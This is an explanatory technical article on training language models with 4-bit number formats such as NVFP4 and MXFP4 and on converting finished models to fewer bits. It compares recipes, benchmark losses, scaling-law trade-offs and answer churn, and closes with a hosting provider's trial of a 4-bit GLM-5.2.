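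### NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* combines four measures. NVIDIA's engineers trained a 12-billion-parameter model with all four for 3.43 trillion tokens, then removed one measure at a time, and the loss got worse in each case. A smaller model with none of the measures diverged early in training, and stochastic rounding alone did not prevent this.

Keeping some linear layers in BF16 prevents divergence, and the last layers matter most. A 1.2-billion-parameter model was stable with its last four blocks in BF16, or with its first two and last two, but not with its first four. 4-bit rounding caused larger errors in the weight gradients of the last layers. The 12-billion-parameter model kept ten blocks in BF16, but the ablation suggests that keeping only the last four would have been enough for stability.

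Random Hadamard transforms keep one outlier from reducing the accuracy of the other values in its block. The recipe uses them only in the multiplication that produces weight gradients, which combines activations with output gradients and doesn't involve the weights. In the other two multiplications, they would change how the weights are rounded, and the rounding would differ between the forward and backward passes. Randomly flipping signs before the transform made no difference in the 1.2-billion-parameter model but helped the 12-billion-parameter one.

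Two-dimensional scaling, in which each 16-by-16 square of weights shares one scale, keeps the rounded weights the same in the forward and backward passes. The squares fit the weights less closely than strips of 16, but still gave a lower loss than strips that rounded differently in the two passes. Activations can also round differently, but in the 1.2-billion-parameter model this did harm only late in training. According to NVIDIA, inconsistent weights do more harm because their errors enter the gradients that travel back through every earlier layer.

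Stochastic rounding prevents small gradients from all rounding the same way. Training the 12-billion-parameter model required it for the gradients entering both matrix multiplications in the backward pass. Applying it to weights or activations made the 1.2-billion-parameter model diverge.

### The 12-billion-parameter run

The full run covered 10 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA trained an FP8 model on the same data for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss stayed less than 1% above the FP8 model's for most of the run. The gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% during the last fifth, when the learning rate was falling.

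The benchmark scores barely reflect this gap. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did better on GSM8K, a school mathematics test (92.27% against 89.08%), and worse on MBPP+, a programming test (55.91% against 59.11%). NVIDIA suspects noise in the programming result, because the 4-bit model's MBPP+ score dropped at the last checkpoint.

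Noise may also explain why the MMLU-Pro scores are so close. When Agrusa and colleagues trained two other models three times each with this recipe, MMLU-Pro scores varied by about 3 points between repeats. Those models were weaker and were trained on a tenth as many tokens, so the 12-billion-parameter model may vary less. Still, one pair of runs cannot rule out a real difference of a point or so. NVIDIA also ran both models in BF16 for these tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how the 4-bit-trained model performs at 4-bit inference.

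Switching to BF16 near the end of training can recover most of the lost accuracy. When NVIDIA switched after 8.2 trillion tokens, the final loss matched that of the FP8 run. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with about 6% of the run's total computation in BF16. Switching only the backward pass did not help, although *FP4 All the Way* had reported that it did. Switching just before the end helped less, presumably because the learning rate was by then too low for the weights to change much.

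### MXFP4 and weights that flip

NVIDIA also compared the two 4-bit formats in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. NVFP4's loss was about 1.5% higher than BF16's, and the loss with MXFP4, which has larger blocks and coarser scales, was about 2.5% higher. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

If reducing the loss by one percentage point takes 36% more tokens, then closing a gap of 1.5 points takes almost 60% more. This is a rough extrapolation, but it means that 4-bit training has to be much faster than BF16 to be worthwhile when the final loss is what matters.

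*Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines another source of loss, *weight oscillation*. A master weight close to the midpoint between two 4-bit values can cross it repeatedly. On the 4-bit grid, for example, 2.49 rounds to 2 and 2.51 to 3, so a tiny change in the master weight makes the weight used in the multiplication jump by a whole step. A changing block scale can cause the same jumps.

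Their fix tracks how far each master weight and its rounded value move over 200 steps. If the rounded value has moved more than four times as far as the master weight, the software sets the master weight to its current rounded value, well away from the midpoint. In a 20-billion-parameter model, this reduced the final loss from 3.342 to 3.335, compared with 3.328 in BF16.

Wang and colleagues report that the 4-bit run then needed 5% more steps than BF16 to reach a target loss, down from 20%. But they checked the loss only every 768 steps, and 5% equals one of those intervals, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower. The run was also short, at about 2.1 billion tokens. Three other techniques made individual multiplications more accurate without improving the trained model, so more accurate multiplications don't reliably produce a better model.

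Training can benefit from 4-bit numbers even without 4-bit circuits. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes training a 671-billion-parameter model with activations in MXFP4 on chips that can multiply only in 8 bits or more. The software converts the numbers to FP8 before multiplying, so the savings are in memory and communication. Convergence was comparable to that of FP8 training.

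### Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 4-bit run of 25 trillion tokens, longer than the larger Ultra's. The 120-billion-parameter model uses the same four measures but keeps more parts in higher precision. The last 15% of the network, the attention projections, the embeddings and the layers that predict extra tokens stay in BF16. Mamba layers are an alternative to attention that needs less compute. One matrix in each uses MXFP8 because NVFP4 had rounded many of its values to zero in smaller models.

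By the end of training, about 7% of the model's parameters had a weight gradient of exactly zero. To find out why, the engineers trained the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano on a trillion tokens in both NVFP4 and BF16, and found roughly three times as many zero gradients with NVFP4. Many came from the 16-by-16 squares of weights that share a scale. When a square contains channels with large weights and channels with small ones, the large weights set the scale and the small ones round to zero, so gradients can no longer pass back through them.

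It is unclear how harmful this is. The BF16 model also had many gradients below 10⁻¹² and reached a similar number of exact zeros, but much later in training. Switching the 4-bit model to BF16 returned the number of exact zeros to normal. NVIDIA's engineers think weak channels probably fade sooner in 4 bits.

They also tested a late switch to higher precision on Super, moving everything to MXFP8 at 19 trillion tokens and training for another 1.6 trillion. The loss improved but benchmark scores did not, so the final model used the 4-bit recipe throughout.

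NVIDIA used nearly the same recipe to train Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens. The model activates 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token. A full BF16 run for comparison would have cost more than the model, so the engineers measured the loss gap against three BF16 branches of the run, each 74 billion tokens long.

| Start of BF16 branch | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion |
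|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The average gap was below 0.4%, smaller than in NVIDIA's earlier models. By the last row, both versions were diverging and their losses were similarly bad, so the 0.03% gap there is not a sign of recovery.

A short branch is only a proxy for a full BF16 run. It immediately shows how much the loss improves when the forward pass stops rounding to 4 bits. But it starts from weights trained in 4 bits for trillions of tokens, and 74 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the run, may be too few to make up for what the model didn't learn during that training. In the first two branches, the gap was larger at the end than at the start, so it might have grown further in a longer branch.

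The timing of the branches probably also makes the gap look smaller. In the 12-billion-parameter run, the gap grew by more than half while the learning rate fell. Ultra's first two branches came long before its learning rate fell, and the third came from the part of the run that NVIDIA abandoned because it diverged. The final gap could therefore be well above 0.4%. But the 12-billion-parameter model recovered fully when it switched early enough, which suggests that a long branch can be a good substitute for a full run.

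### Which parts of a recipe matter?

Agrusa and colleagues compared 4-bit recipes with full BF16 runs of a trillion tokens, using an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. They combined the best techniques into a recipe called Mosaic, which uses MS-EDEN for gradients, the better-of-two-scales method for weights and activations, and Hadamard transforms in both backward multiplications. Mosaic also replaces the square weight blocks with strips, which requires rounding the already rounded weights again for the backward pass.

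| Model | Tokens | Format and recipe | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 10 trillion | NVFP4, NVIDIA | full FP8 run | just over 1.5% |
| 8B | 1 trillion | MXFP4, NVIDIA | full BF16 run | about 2.5% |
| 8B | 1 trillion | NVFP4, Mosaic | full BF16 run | under 1.2% |
| 30B, 3B active | 1 trillion | NVFP4, Mosaic | full BF16 run | under 0.81% |
| 20B | 2.1 billion | MXFP4, Wang and colleagues | full BF16 run | 0.2% |
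| 550B, 55B active | 20 trillion | NVFP4, NVIDIA | short BF16 branches | under 0.4% |

Compared with NVIDIA's recipe, Mosaic reduced the gap by 0.24 percentage points in the dense model and 0.36 in the mixture-of-experts model. Repeated runs differed by at most 0.06% in training loss, so this is probably a real improvement. The improvement hardly shows in benchmarks, where only two of twelve comparisons differed by more than repeated runs did, both in Mosaic's favour.

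Training still needed some 16-bit layers despite better rounding. With every layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, even with Mosaic. Closely related recipes had worked without 16-bit layers in small models on shorter runs.

The rankings in the 30-billion-parameter model also took well over 150 billion tokens to settle, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Short tests can catch a recipe that fails quickly, but they are therefore a poor way to choose between two that work. This limitation applies to much of the research on 4-bit training. In *TetraJet-v2*, for example, Chen, Liu and colleagues report cutting the gap to BF16 by about half, in models of up to 370 million parameters trained on up to 212 billion tokens.

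*Dory1.0-4B* (2026), however, describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained in NVFP4 for 4.5 trillion tokens without keeping the first or last decoder layers in 16-bit precision. This phase ran about 20% faster than in BF16. Training then continued in BF16 to 6 trillion tokens while the learning rate fell. The model is a "normalized GPT", a design that keeps weight and activation vectors at a fixed length. This may limit the outliers that make the last layers of other models so sensitive to low precision. The model's small size could also have helped.

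### Four bits forward, eight bits back

Thinking Machines Lab made a different compromise for Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). It used NVFP4 for the forward pass in the expert layers and MXFP8 with stochastic rounding for the backward pass. This avoids the bias of 4-bit gradients but gives up the fastest arithmetic for most of the computation.

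The speedup over full MXFP8 training was 8% in pretraining and 20% in reinforcement learning. It was larger in reinforcement learning because the model spends much of that stage generating text, and smaller weights take less time to fetch. Thinking Machines Lab used the same number formats throughout pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the weights adapted to 4-bit rounding during training and the finished 4-bit model needed no separate calibration. The Nemotron models, by contrast, were released in BF16 along with separately converted 4-bit versions.

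### When does 4-bit training pay?

A 4-bit run can have a higher loss than an 8-bit run of the same length and still be the better use of a budget, because the time it saves can go into a larger model or more data. Castro and colleagues express this trade-off as a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = \left(\frac{A}{(N \cdot \text{eff}_N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D \cdot \text{eff}_D)^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma} + E$$

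Rounding in the forward pass reduces the model's effective parameter count by the factor $\text{eff}_N$, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of training data by the factor $\text{eff}_D$. Both factors are 1 without rounding losses. The other constants come from runs at higher precision: $A = 152{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.589$, $B = 525{,}000$, $\beta = 0.544$, $\gamma = 0.274$ and $E = 1.35$.

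The two passes favour different kinds of rounding, as these results for MXFP4 show:

| Rounding method | Mean squared error | $\text{eff}_N$ in the forward pass | $\text{eff}_D$ in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.0284 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| To nearest | 0.0140 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| QuEST | 0.0135 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

QuEST applies a Hadamard transform and then chooses the scale that gives the smallest error, even if that clips some values. It is the best of the three in the forward pass, where the size of the error matters most. In the backward pass, measured at 800 tokens per parameter, it is by far the worst because its errors are biased. Rounding to nearest did better than stochastic rounding in short runs, but stochastic rounding overtook it at around 400 tokens per parameter, which fits the idea that bias builds up over time.

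Castro and colleagues used these results to build Quartet, which uses QuEST in the forward pass and stochastic rounding in the backward pass, with all three matrix multiplications in MXFP4. Its fitted factors are 0.64 for parameters and 0.94 for data, so a Quartet model with 100 million parameters should perform like an ordinary model with 64 million parameters trained on 6% less data.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 2.12 in FP8 and 2.15 with Quartet, a gap of 1.8%. That is of the same order as the 2.5% that NVIDIA measured for MXFP4 at this size, with a different recipe and different data. There are two ways to use the time that 4-bit training saves:

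- **More data.** Quartet would need about three times as many tokens to match FP8. Four-bit arithmetic would have to be three times as fast as 8-bit, while many chips manage only twice.
- **A larger model.** If 4-bit training is twice as fast, a 16-billion-parameter model takes as long to train on the same data as the 8-billion-parameter model in FP8. The formula gives it a loss of 2.10, slightly better than FP8. In 4 bits, it also takes up about as much memory as the smaller model in 8 bits.

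The larger model breaks even when the whole job runs about 1.6 times as fast as in FP8. With 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the threshold rises to about 1.8, because losing effective data matters more when data is scarce. Castro and colleagues measured training speedups of up to 1.8 times for the layers of a single block on an RTX 5090. They also calculated that 4 bits might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

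Whole training jobs may not reach that threshold. Chen and colleagues report 1.67 times the speed of FP8 with their small models, but Thinking Machines Lab sped up pretraining by only 8%. The lab's threshold should be lower, however, because its recipe uses the finer NVFP4 format and keeps the backward pass in 8 bits, so it should lose less accuracy than Quartet. The formula is also uncertain at this scale, because Castro and colleagues fitted it to models with 30 to 200 million parameters.

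### Fewer than 4 bits

BitNet, published by Microsoft researchers in 2023, uses even coarser weights, allowing only −1 and +1. A later version adds 0, so each weight carries about 1.58 bits of information. This ternary version divides each weight by the average magnitude in its matrix and rounds to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1, so that 0.9, −0.2, 0.05 and −1.1 become 1, 0, 0 and −1. Multiplying by such weights takes only additions and subtractions, and the finished model is very small. Training benefits much less, because it still needs high-precision master weights and gradients, and current data-centre chips have no ternary circuits. In 2025, Microsoft released a ternary model with 2 billion parameters and 8-bit activations, trained on 4 trillion tokens, that scored close to ordinary models of similar size. QuEST also trained models with both weights and activations in 1 bit, but found that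 4 bits gave the best accuracy for a given model size in bytes.

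## What does a finished model lose when it is converted to fewer bits?

Converting a finished model from 16 bits to 8 usually changes its benchmark scores very little. A careful conversion to 4 bits often lowers them by a point or two at most, but some models and tasks lose far more. The size of the drop depends on how the software chooses the rounded values, which layers it leaves in higher precision, and whether the developer trained the model for the coarser format.

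### Rounding weights separately or together

The simplest form of post-training quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on its block's scaled grid. Such conversions take little compute compared with training. Converting Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 45 minutes on 16 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's guide.

Rounding to nearest makes each weight's own error as small as possible. But the error that affects the model is the one in the layer's output, where errors from different weights can add up or cancel. GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues published in 2022, therefore looks for rounded weights $\hat W$ that keep the output close to the original:

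$$\min_{\hat W}\; \lVert XW - X\hat W \rVert^2$$

Here $X$ holds the layer's inputs for a small sample of text, the *calibration data*. For each column of $W$, the software works in four steps:

1. Compute $H = X^{\top}X$, which records how large each input tends to be and which inputs rise and fall together.
2. Round one weight, $w_q$, to its nearest grid value $\hat w_q$.
3. Adjust the weights that still await rounding to make up for the error, by

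$$\delta = -\,\frac{w_q - \hat w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}$$

4. Go on to the next weight, with $H$ now covering only the weights that remain.

Suppose two weights, 1.4 and 2.4, must be rounded to whole numbers, and their inputs each have a typical size of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Rounding to nearest gives 1 and 2. Both weights are now 0.4 too small, and because their inputs usually have the same sign, the errors add up to a mean squared output error of 0.61. GPTQ also rounds 1.4 to 1, but then raises the other weight by 0.9 × 0.4 to 2.76, which rounds to 3. That weight's error grows from 0.4 to 0.6, but the mean squared output error falls to 0.09.

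### Rescaling and rotating

Another group of methods changes the numbers before rounding them. Multiplying an input channel's weights by a factor $s$ and dividing its activations by the same factor leaves the layer's output unchanged:

$$XW = \big(X\,\text{diag}(s)^{-1}\big)\big(\text{diag}(s)\,W\big)$$

AWQ (Lin and colleagues, 2023) scales up the weights that multiply large activations, since errors in those weights do the most harm, and scales down the activations to match. Suppose a weight of 1.4 multiplies an activation of 10, and weights must be rounded to whole numbers. Rounding the weight to 1 gives an output of 10 instead of 14. If the weight is first doubled to 2.8 and the activation halved to 5, the weight rounds to 3 and the output is 15. The largest possible output error also halves, as long as doubling the weight doesn't raise the scale of its block. AWQ bases each channel's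 scaling factor on its average activation, then tries several strengths of scaling and keeps the best. It normally leaves activations in 16 bits, so shrinking them doesn't make them less precise.

SmoothQuant (Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same identity for models that round activations as well. Activations tend to have outliers in a few fixed channels, while weights are more even, so SmoothQuant moves part of the outliers' size into the weights. The factor for channel $j$ is

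$$s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.5, a channel whose largest activation is 64 and largest weight is 1 gets a factor of 8, which makes both maxima 8. The software can usually merge the division into the preceding normalization layer, so it adds no time when the model runs.

Rotations mix channels instead of rescaling them. The software multiplies activations by an orthogonal matrix and weights by its transpose. The orthogonal matrix is often a Hadamard matrix, which is also used to spread outliers during training. In a finished model, the rotated weights can be saved in the model file. QuaRot (2024) uses fixed rotations, while SpinQuant (2024) learns them from calibration data.

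### Which methods do developers use in 2026?

GPTQ and AWQ were developed when most 4-bit models had integer weights, and they are still common for such models. GPTQ is also the baseline for newer research. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) refines GPTQ. When it converted the 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to 4 bits, the model lost an average of 0.19% on four reasoning benchmarks. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) studies how different conversion techniques interact.

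The small blocks of NVFP4 reduce the need for some of the older methods, because they limit the reach of each outlier. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), Egiazarian and colleagues found that this largely cancels the benefit of the usual outlier treatments. Choosing good block scales then becomes more important. NVIDIA compared three ways of doing so with GPTQ on Nemotron 3 Super:

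| Version | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | AA-LCR (long context) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 83.5 | 79.9 | 72.9 | 53.0 |
| NVFP4, scale from largest value | 83.0 | 79.3 | 70.2 | 55.5 |
| NVFP4, scale with least weight error | 83.3 | 79.9 | 71.4 | 56.8 |
| NVFP4, scale with least output error | 83.1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 57.1 |
| NVFP4, GPTQ | 83.1 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 57.9 |

Of the four 4-bit versions, GPTQ scored highest on two tests and lowest on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. All four scored 2.5 to 4.9 points higher than the BF16 original on the long-context test. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so differences of a few points on that test probably reflect noise.

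For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA chose the method of Cook and colleagues, which tries two scales for each block. This method reduced the typical squared error in the expert weights by 16.4%. A wider search for the best scale reduced the error by another 27.1% but did not consistently improve benchmark scores.

The best method also depended on which layers used NVFP4. With the routed experts in NVFP4 and the Mamba layers in FP8, the two-scale method kept a median of 98.5% of the BF16 score across six benchmarks. When the engineers also put the Mamba layers in NVFP4, it kept only 84.7%, while ordinary scales kept 98.3%.

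### Rounding the KV cache

Servers often store the KV cache in 8 bits even when the model's arithmetic uses another format. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra's 4-bit release uses an FP8 cache. Keys tend to have outliers in fixed channels, so KIVI, a 2024 method that stores the cache in as few as 2 bits, gives each key channel its own scales but scales the value vectors token by token.

A server rounds each key and value once, when it stores them. Mamba layers keep a running state that the model rewrites after every token, so rounding errors can build up. NVIDIA measured this on Nemotron 3 Super by comparing smaller formats with an FP32 state. Storing the state in FP16 with rounding to nearest lowered accuracy by 1.1% and made answers 10% longer. Stochastic rounding removed nearly all of both effects. FP8 with rounding to nearest lowered accuracy by 4.7% and made answers 25% longer.

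### Training with the rounding in place

Quantization-aware training goes further than any of these methods because the whole network can adapt to the rounding (*QATFactory*, 2026). The optimizer updates master weights and the forward pass uses rounded copies, as in low-precision pretraining.

Rounding poses a difficulty for the backward pass. A small change in a master weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The *straight-through estimator* ignores the rounding step when it computes the gradient:

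$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat w}$$

Suppose a master weight of 2.4 rounds to 2, but a larger weight would reduce the loss. Training then raises the master weight until it passes 2.5 and rounds to 3. If neither value works well, the other weights can change to compensate. GPTQ makes similar adjustments within one layer, but QAT makes them across the whole network to reduce the training loss.

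*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that, after pretraining, rounds the FP32 master weights of the expert layers to MXFP4 and then converts the result to FP8 for the multiplications. The conversion to FP8 is exact because MXFP4's scales are powers of two, so applying them changes only a number's exponent. FP8 has enough exponent bits as long as the largest scale within a block of 128 by 128 weights is at most 16,384 times the smallest, a limit that follows from the two formats. DeepSeek could therefore reuse its FP8 training software without changes. Converting NVFP4 to FP8 is not exact in the same way, because NVFP4's fractional scales add mantissa bits. NVIDIA found that converting Nemotron's NVFP4 weights directly to FP8 severely damaged accuracy.

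DeepSeek also used 4-bit training for the part of the attention mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to read. It applied the same rounding to the teacher models whose answers the final model learned from. During reinforcement learning, the model generated text with real 4-bit weights, as it does in deployment.

### Training for the shipped format, or converting later

Several labs now release models trained for 4 bits, while other 4-bit models were converted after training.

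| Model | 4-bit parts | How the 4-bit version came about |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | expert weights in MXFP4 | OpenAI post-trained the model with rounding |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI, 2025) | expert weights in INT4 | Moonshot used QAT in post-training |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | expert weights and part of attention in MXFP4 | DeepSeek used QAT in post-training, including reinforcement learning |
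| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | expert weights in MXFP4, with MXFP8 activations | Moonshot used QAT from supervised fine-tuning onward |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra NVFP4 (NVIDIA, 2026) | routed experts in NVFP4 | NVIDIA converted its own BF16 release |
| GLM-5.2 NVFP4 (2026) | most expert layers in NVFP4 | a third party converted Zhipu's FP8 release |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) attributes the choice to memory, since it lets the smaller model, with 21 billion parameters, run on systems with 16 GB. Moonshot was also concerned about accuracy. According to the Kimi announcement of K2 Thinking, reasoning models write very long answers, and ordinary quantization often makes these models much worse. With QAT, K2 Thinking generated text about twice as fast. The Kimi announcement of K3 adds that Moonshot picked MXFP4 and MXFP8 because a wide range of hardware supports them.

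Moonshot's scores for K2 Thinking all come from the INT4 model, so they reflect the performance users can expect. The announcement gives no scores for a version without rounding, so readers can't tell how much the rounding lowered them. Measuring that exactly would require training the same model twice, once with rounding and once without.

Conversions of such models give some indirect evidence. NVIDIA (2026) explains on the model page for its NVFP4 copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that the 4-bit weights carry over exactly, because MXFP4 and NVFP4 share the same grid and only the block scales need rewriting. The new rounding affects the activations. Score changes on six benchmarks ranged from −1.0 to +0.4 points, with the largest drop on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. For Kimi K3, which NVIDIA (2026) converted without calibration data, the changes ranged from −0.8 to +0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro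 stayed within a point on five of six tests and gained 1.8 on the other, but NVIDIA (2026) ran most of those tests only once.

These comparisons show that a model trained for 4-bit weights loses little when it is further converted to NVFP4, but they don't measure what an ordinary 16-bit model would lose.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra in BF16 and NVFP4

Nemotron 3 Ultra provides a fuller comparison, because NVIDIA tested the BF16 release and its NVFP4 conversion on the same benchmarks.

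| Benchmark | What it tests | BF16 | NVFP4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | science questions | 87.0 | 87.9 | +0.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 26.7 | 26.1 | −0.6 |
| IFBench | following instructions | 81.7 | 82.3 | +0.6 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 44.6 | 43.5 | −1.1 |
| OmniScience | avoiding made-up answers | 78.7 | 75.5 | −3.2 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 65.4 | 65.5 | +0.1 |
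| RULER | retrieval from a million tokens | 94.7 | 94.0 | −0.7 |
| GDPVal | office tasks | 46.7 | 47.9 | +1.2 |
| TauBench V3 | customer service with tools | 70.9 | 70.3 | −0.6 |
| BrowseComp | web research | 44.4 | 41.4 | −3.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | command-line work | 56.4 | 53.9 | −2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairing software | 71.9 | 69.7 | −2.2 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | the same, in more programming languages | 67.7 | 65.8 | −1.9 |

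The short tests show no clear loss, but scores on all three agentic coding tests fell by about 2 points. No single drop is convincing. The 2.2-point drop on SWE-Bench Verified is 11 of 500 tasks, and repeated runs of one model can differ by about as much. In a separate NVIDIA comparison, the NVFP4 model scored 86.4 on GPQA, 1.5 points below its score in the table. Together, the three drops are more suggestive of a real loss, though NVIDIA ran the two versions on different releases of the serving software, which may account for part of the difference.

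Nemotron may also be unusually easy to convert. NVIDIA pretrained it with 4-bit rounding, and the conversion left attention in BF16 and several other layers in FP8, for an average of 5.03 bits per weight.

### Long answers, long documents and other languages

Rounding can change the length of a model's answers as well as their accuracy. On five benchmarks, Nemotron's answers were 4% to 9% longer in NVFP4 than in BF16, which offsets a small part of the speedup. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), a study of earlier reasoning models, did not find that answers got longer. It reported almost no loss of accuracy with 8-bit weights and activations, or with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, but a considerable risk to accuracy at lower precision.

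Models seem to need more bits to handle long documents than short questions. NVIDIA tested an intermediate version of Nemotron at five levels of precision, averaging from 4.85 to 7.19 bits per weight. Nearly all the scores stayed level, but the long-context score rose from 62.3 to 64.7 between 4.85 and 5.03 bits and then levelled off. The improvement came from moving a few layers from NVFP4 to FP8.

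Results for other models vary widely. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose design suppresses outliers. Its NVFP4 version still found every fact hidden in texts of up to 512,000 tokens, although finding a single hidden fact is easier than reasoning over a whole document. *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?* (Mekala et al., 2025) reports an average performance drop of about 0.8% with 8-bit methods, but 4-bit methods caused drops of up to 59% on some long-context tasks. On one task, a 4-bit format reduced the performance of Llama-3.1 70B by 32%, while Qwen-2.5 72B was robust to it.

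Mekala and colleagues also found that the losses tended to be larger when the input was not in English. Such an effect can't be seen in many reports. A.X K2 scored 78.19 in NVFP4 and 78.95 in FP8, but these scores are averages over eleven Korean and English tests. NVIDIA tested Nemotron's BF16 version in ten languages but left those tests out of its comparison with NVFP4. Automatic tests may also miss part of the harm. Marchisio and colleagues reported in 2024 that a 1.7% average drop on automatic tests in Japanese corresponded to a 16% drop in human ratings.

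### Unchanged averages and changed answers

A model can score the same after conversion and still give different answers. If it gets 50 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 50 right that it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same. Dutta and colleagues, in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), called these changes *flips* and found many of them in compressed models with nearly unchanged accuracy. They recommended reporting flips along with accuracy.

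*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured how common this is in published results, using 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one test. The median churn, meaning the share of items that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

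Newer conversions change fewer answers. Median churn was 13.7% in community conversions of models from 2023 and 4.8% in Red Hat's conversions of Llama 3.1. In both groups, churn was still about five times the change in accuracy. Most of these models answered short questions. When a reasoning model picks its words partly at random, two runs of the same version also disagree on some items, so a fair test has to subtract that background churn.

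Churn determines how many test items it takes to show that two models are equally good. Score each item as +1 if only one model gets it right, −1 if only the other does, and 0 if they agree. If the models are equally good overall and disagree on a share $p$ of the items, the measured difference over $n$ items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p/n}$. To certify that the true difference is smaller than a margin $m$, Singh calculates the number of items as

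$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p}}{m}\right)^2$$

Singh converted Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and with AWQ, then tested both versions on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The GPTQ version scored 0.58 points higher, but their results differed on 17.66% of the problems. With a margin of 2 points, the sample-size formula gives 2,730 problems as the number needed.

Even 2,730 items are probably too few. The constant 0.842 gives an 80% chance of ruling out a difference in one direction, but a certificate requires ruling out differences in both directions. With 2,730 items, two equally good models would pass only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,780 items.

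Singh also repeated the conversions with five samples of calibration text. In five of eight combinations of model and test, whether GPTQ or AWQ did better depended on the sample. A single comparison of the two methods is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

Singh examined 16 published equivalence claims. None had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, and none came with item-by-item results for the tests it relied on. The claims may still be correct, and 10 of the 11 that gave enough information to check used enough test items for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula.

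### The GLM-5.2 case

In the summer of 2026, Umans, the coding service that hosted GLM-5.2, compared benchmarks with its users' experience. The NVFP4 copy came with these published scores:

| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| SciCode | 49.9 | 49.0 |
| IFBench | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| AA-LCR | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 97.9 | 98.3 |

Umans offered the model to volunteers from June 29 to July 2. At first the volunteers were delighted with its speed, and some found its work as good as the FP8 version's. Complaints followed as they used it longer. One wrote, "my workflow seems dumb with nvfp4 but was good with fp8". Another reported that the model's reasoning broke down well before the context was long. A volunteer who had called the speed intoxicating switched back to FP8 about three hours later because the model made frequent small mistakes. Umans withdrew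 the model.

The company's explanation is that small errors build up in long sessions, where each step depends on earlier ones. The arithmetic is plausible. If every step must succeed, an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right finishes a 300-step task 74% of the time, while one that gets 99.8% right finishes it 55% of the time. The difference would hardly show on a short benchmark. But coding agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, so real losses may be much smaller.

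The trial comes from a small provider's informal report and can't establish the cause. The volunteers knew which version they were using, and Umans had told them beforehand that it doubted the model's quality and recommended FP8 for serious work. Umans published a handful of comments and no counts of failed tasks. A fault in the serving software could have produced some of the same symptoms.

Umans also concluded that the problem was the lack of QAT, not the NVFP4 format. Its main evidence is Kimi-K2.7-Code, a model trained for 4 bits, which scored 74.1 on SWE-Bench Verified as released and 74.3 after conversion to NVFP4. But Umans judges Kimi by benchmarks and GLM-5.2 by user complaints, and GLM-5.2's benchmarks looked fine too. Kimi's weights were not necessarily on the NVFP4 grid already, so the conversion may have rounded some of them again without visible harm. Umans says that K2.7-Code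 uses the same method as K2 Thinking, which has INT4 weights, and INT4 includes 5 and 7, which NVFP4's grid lacks.

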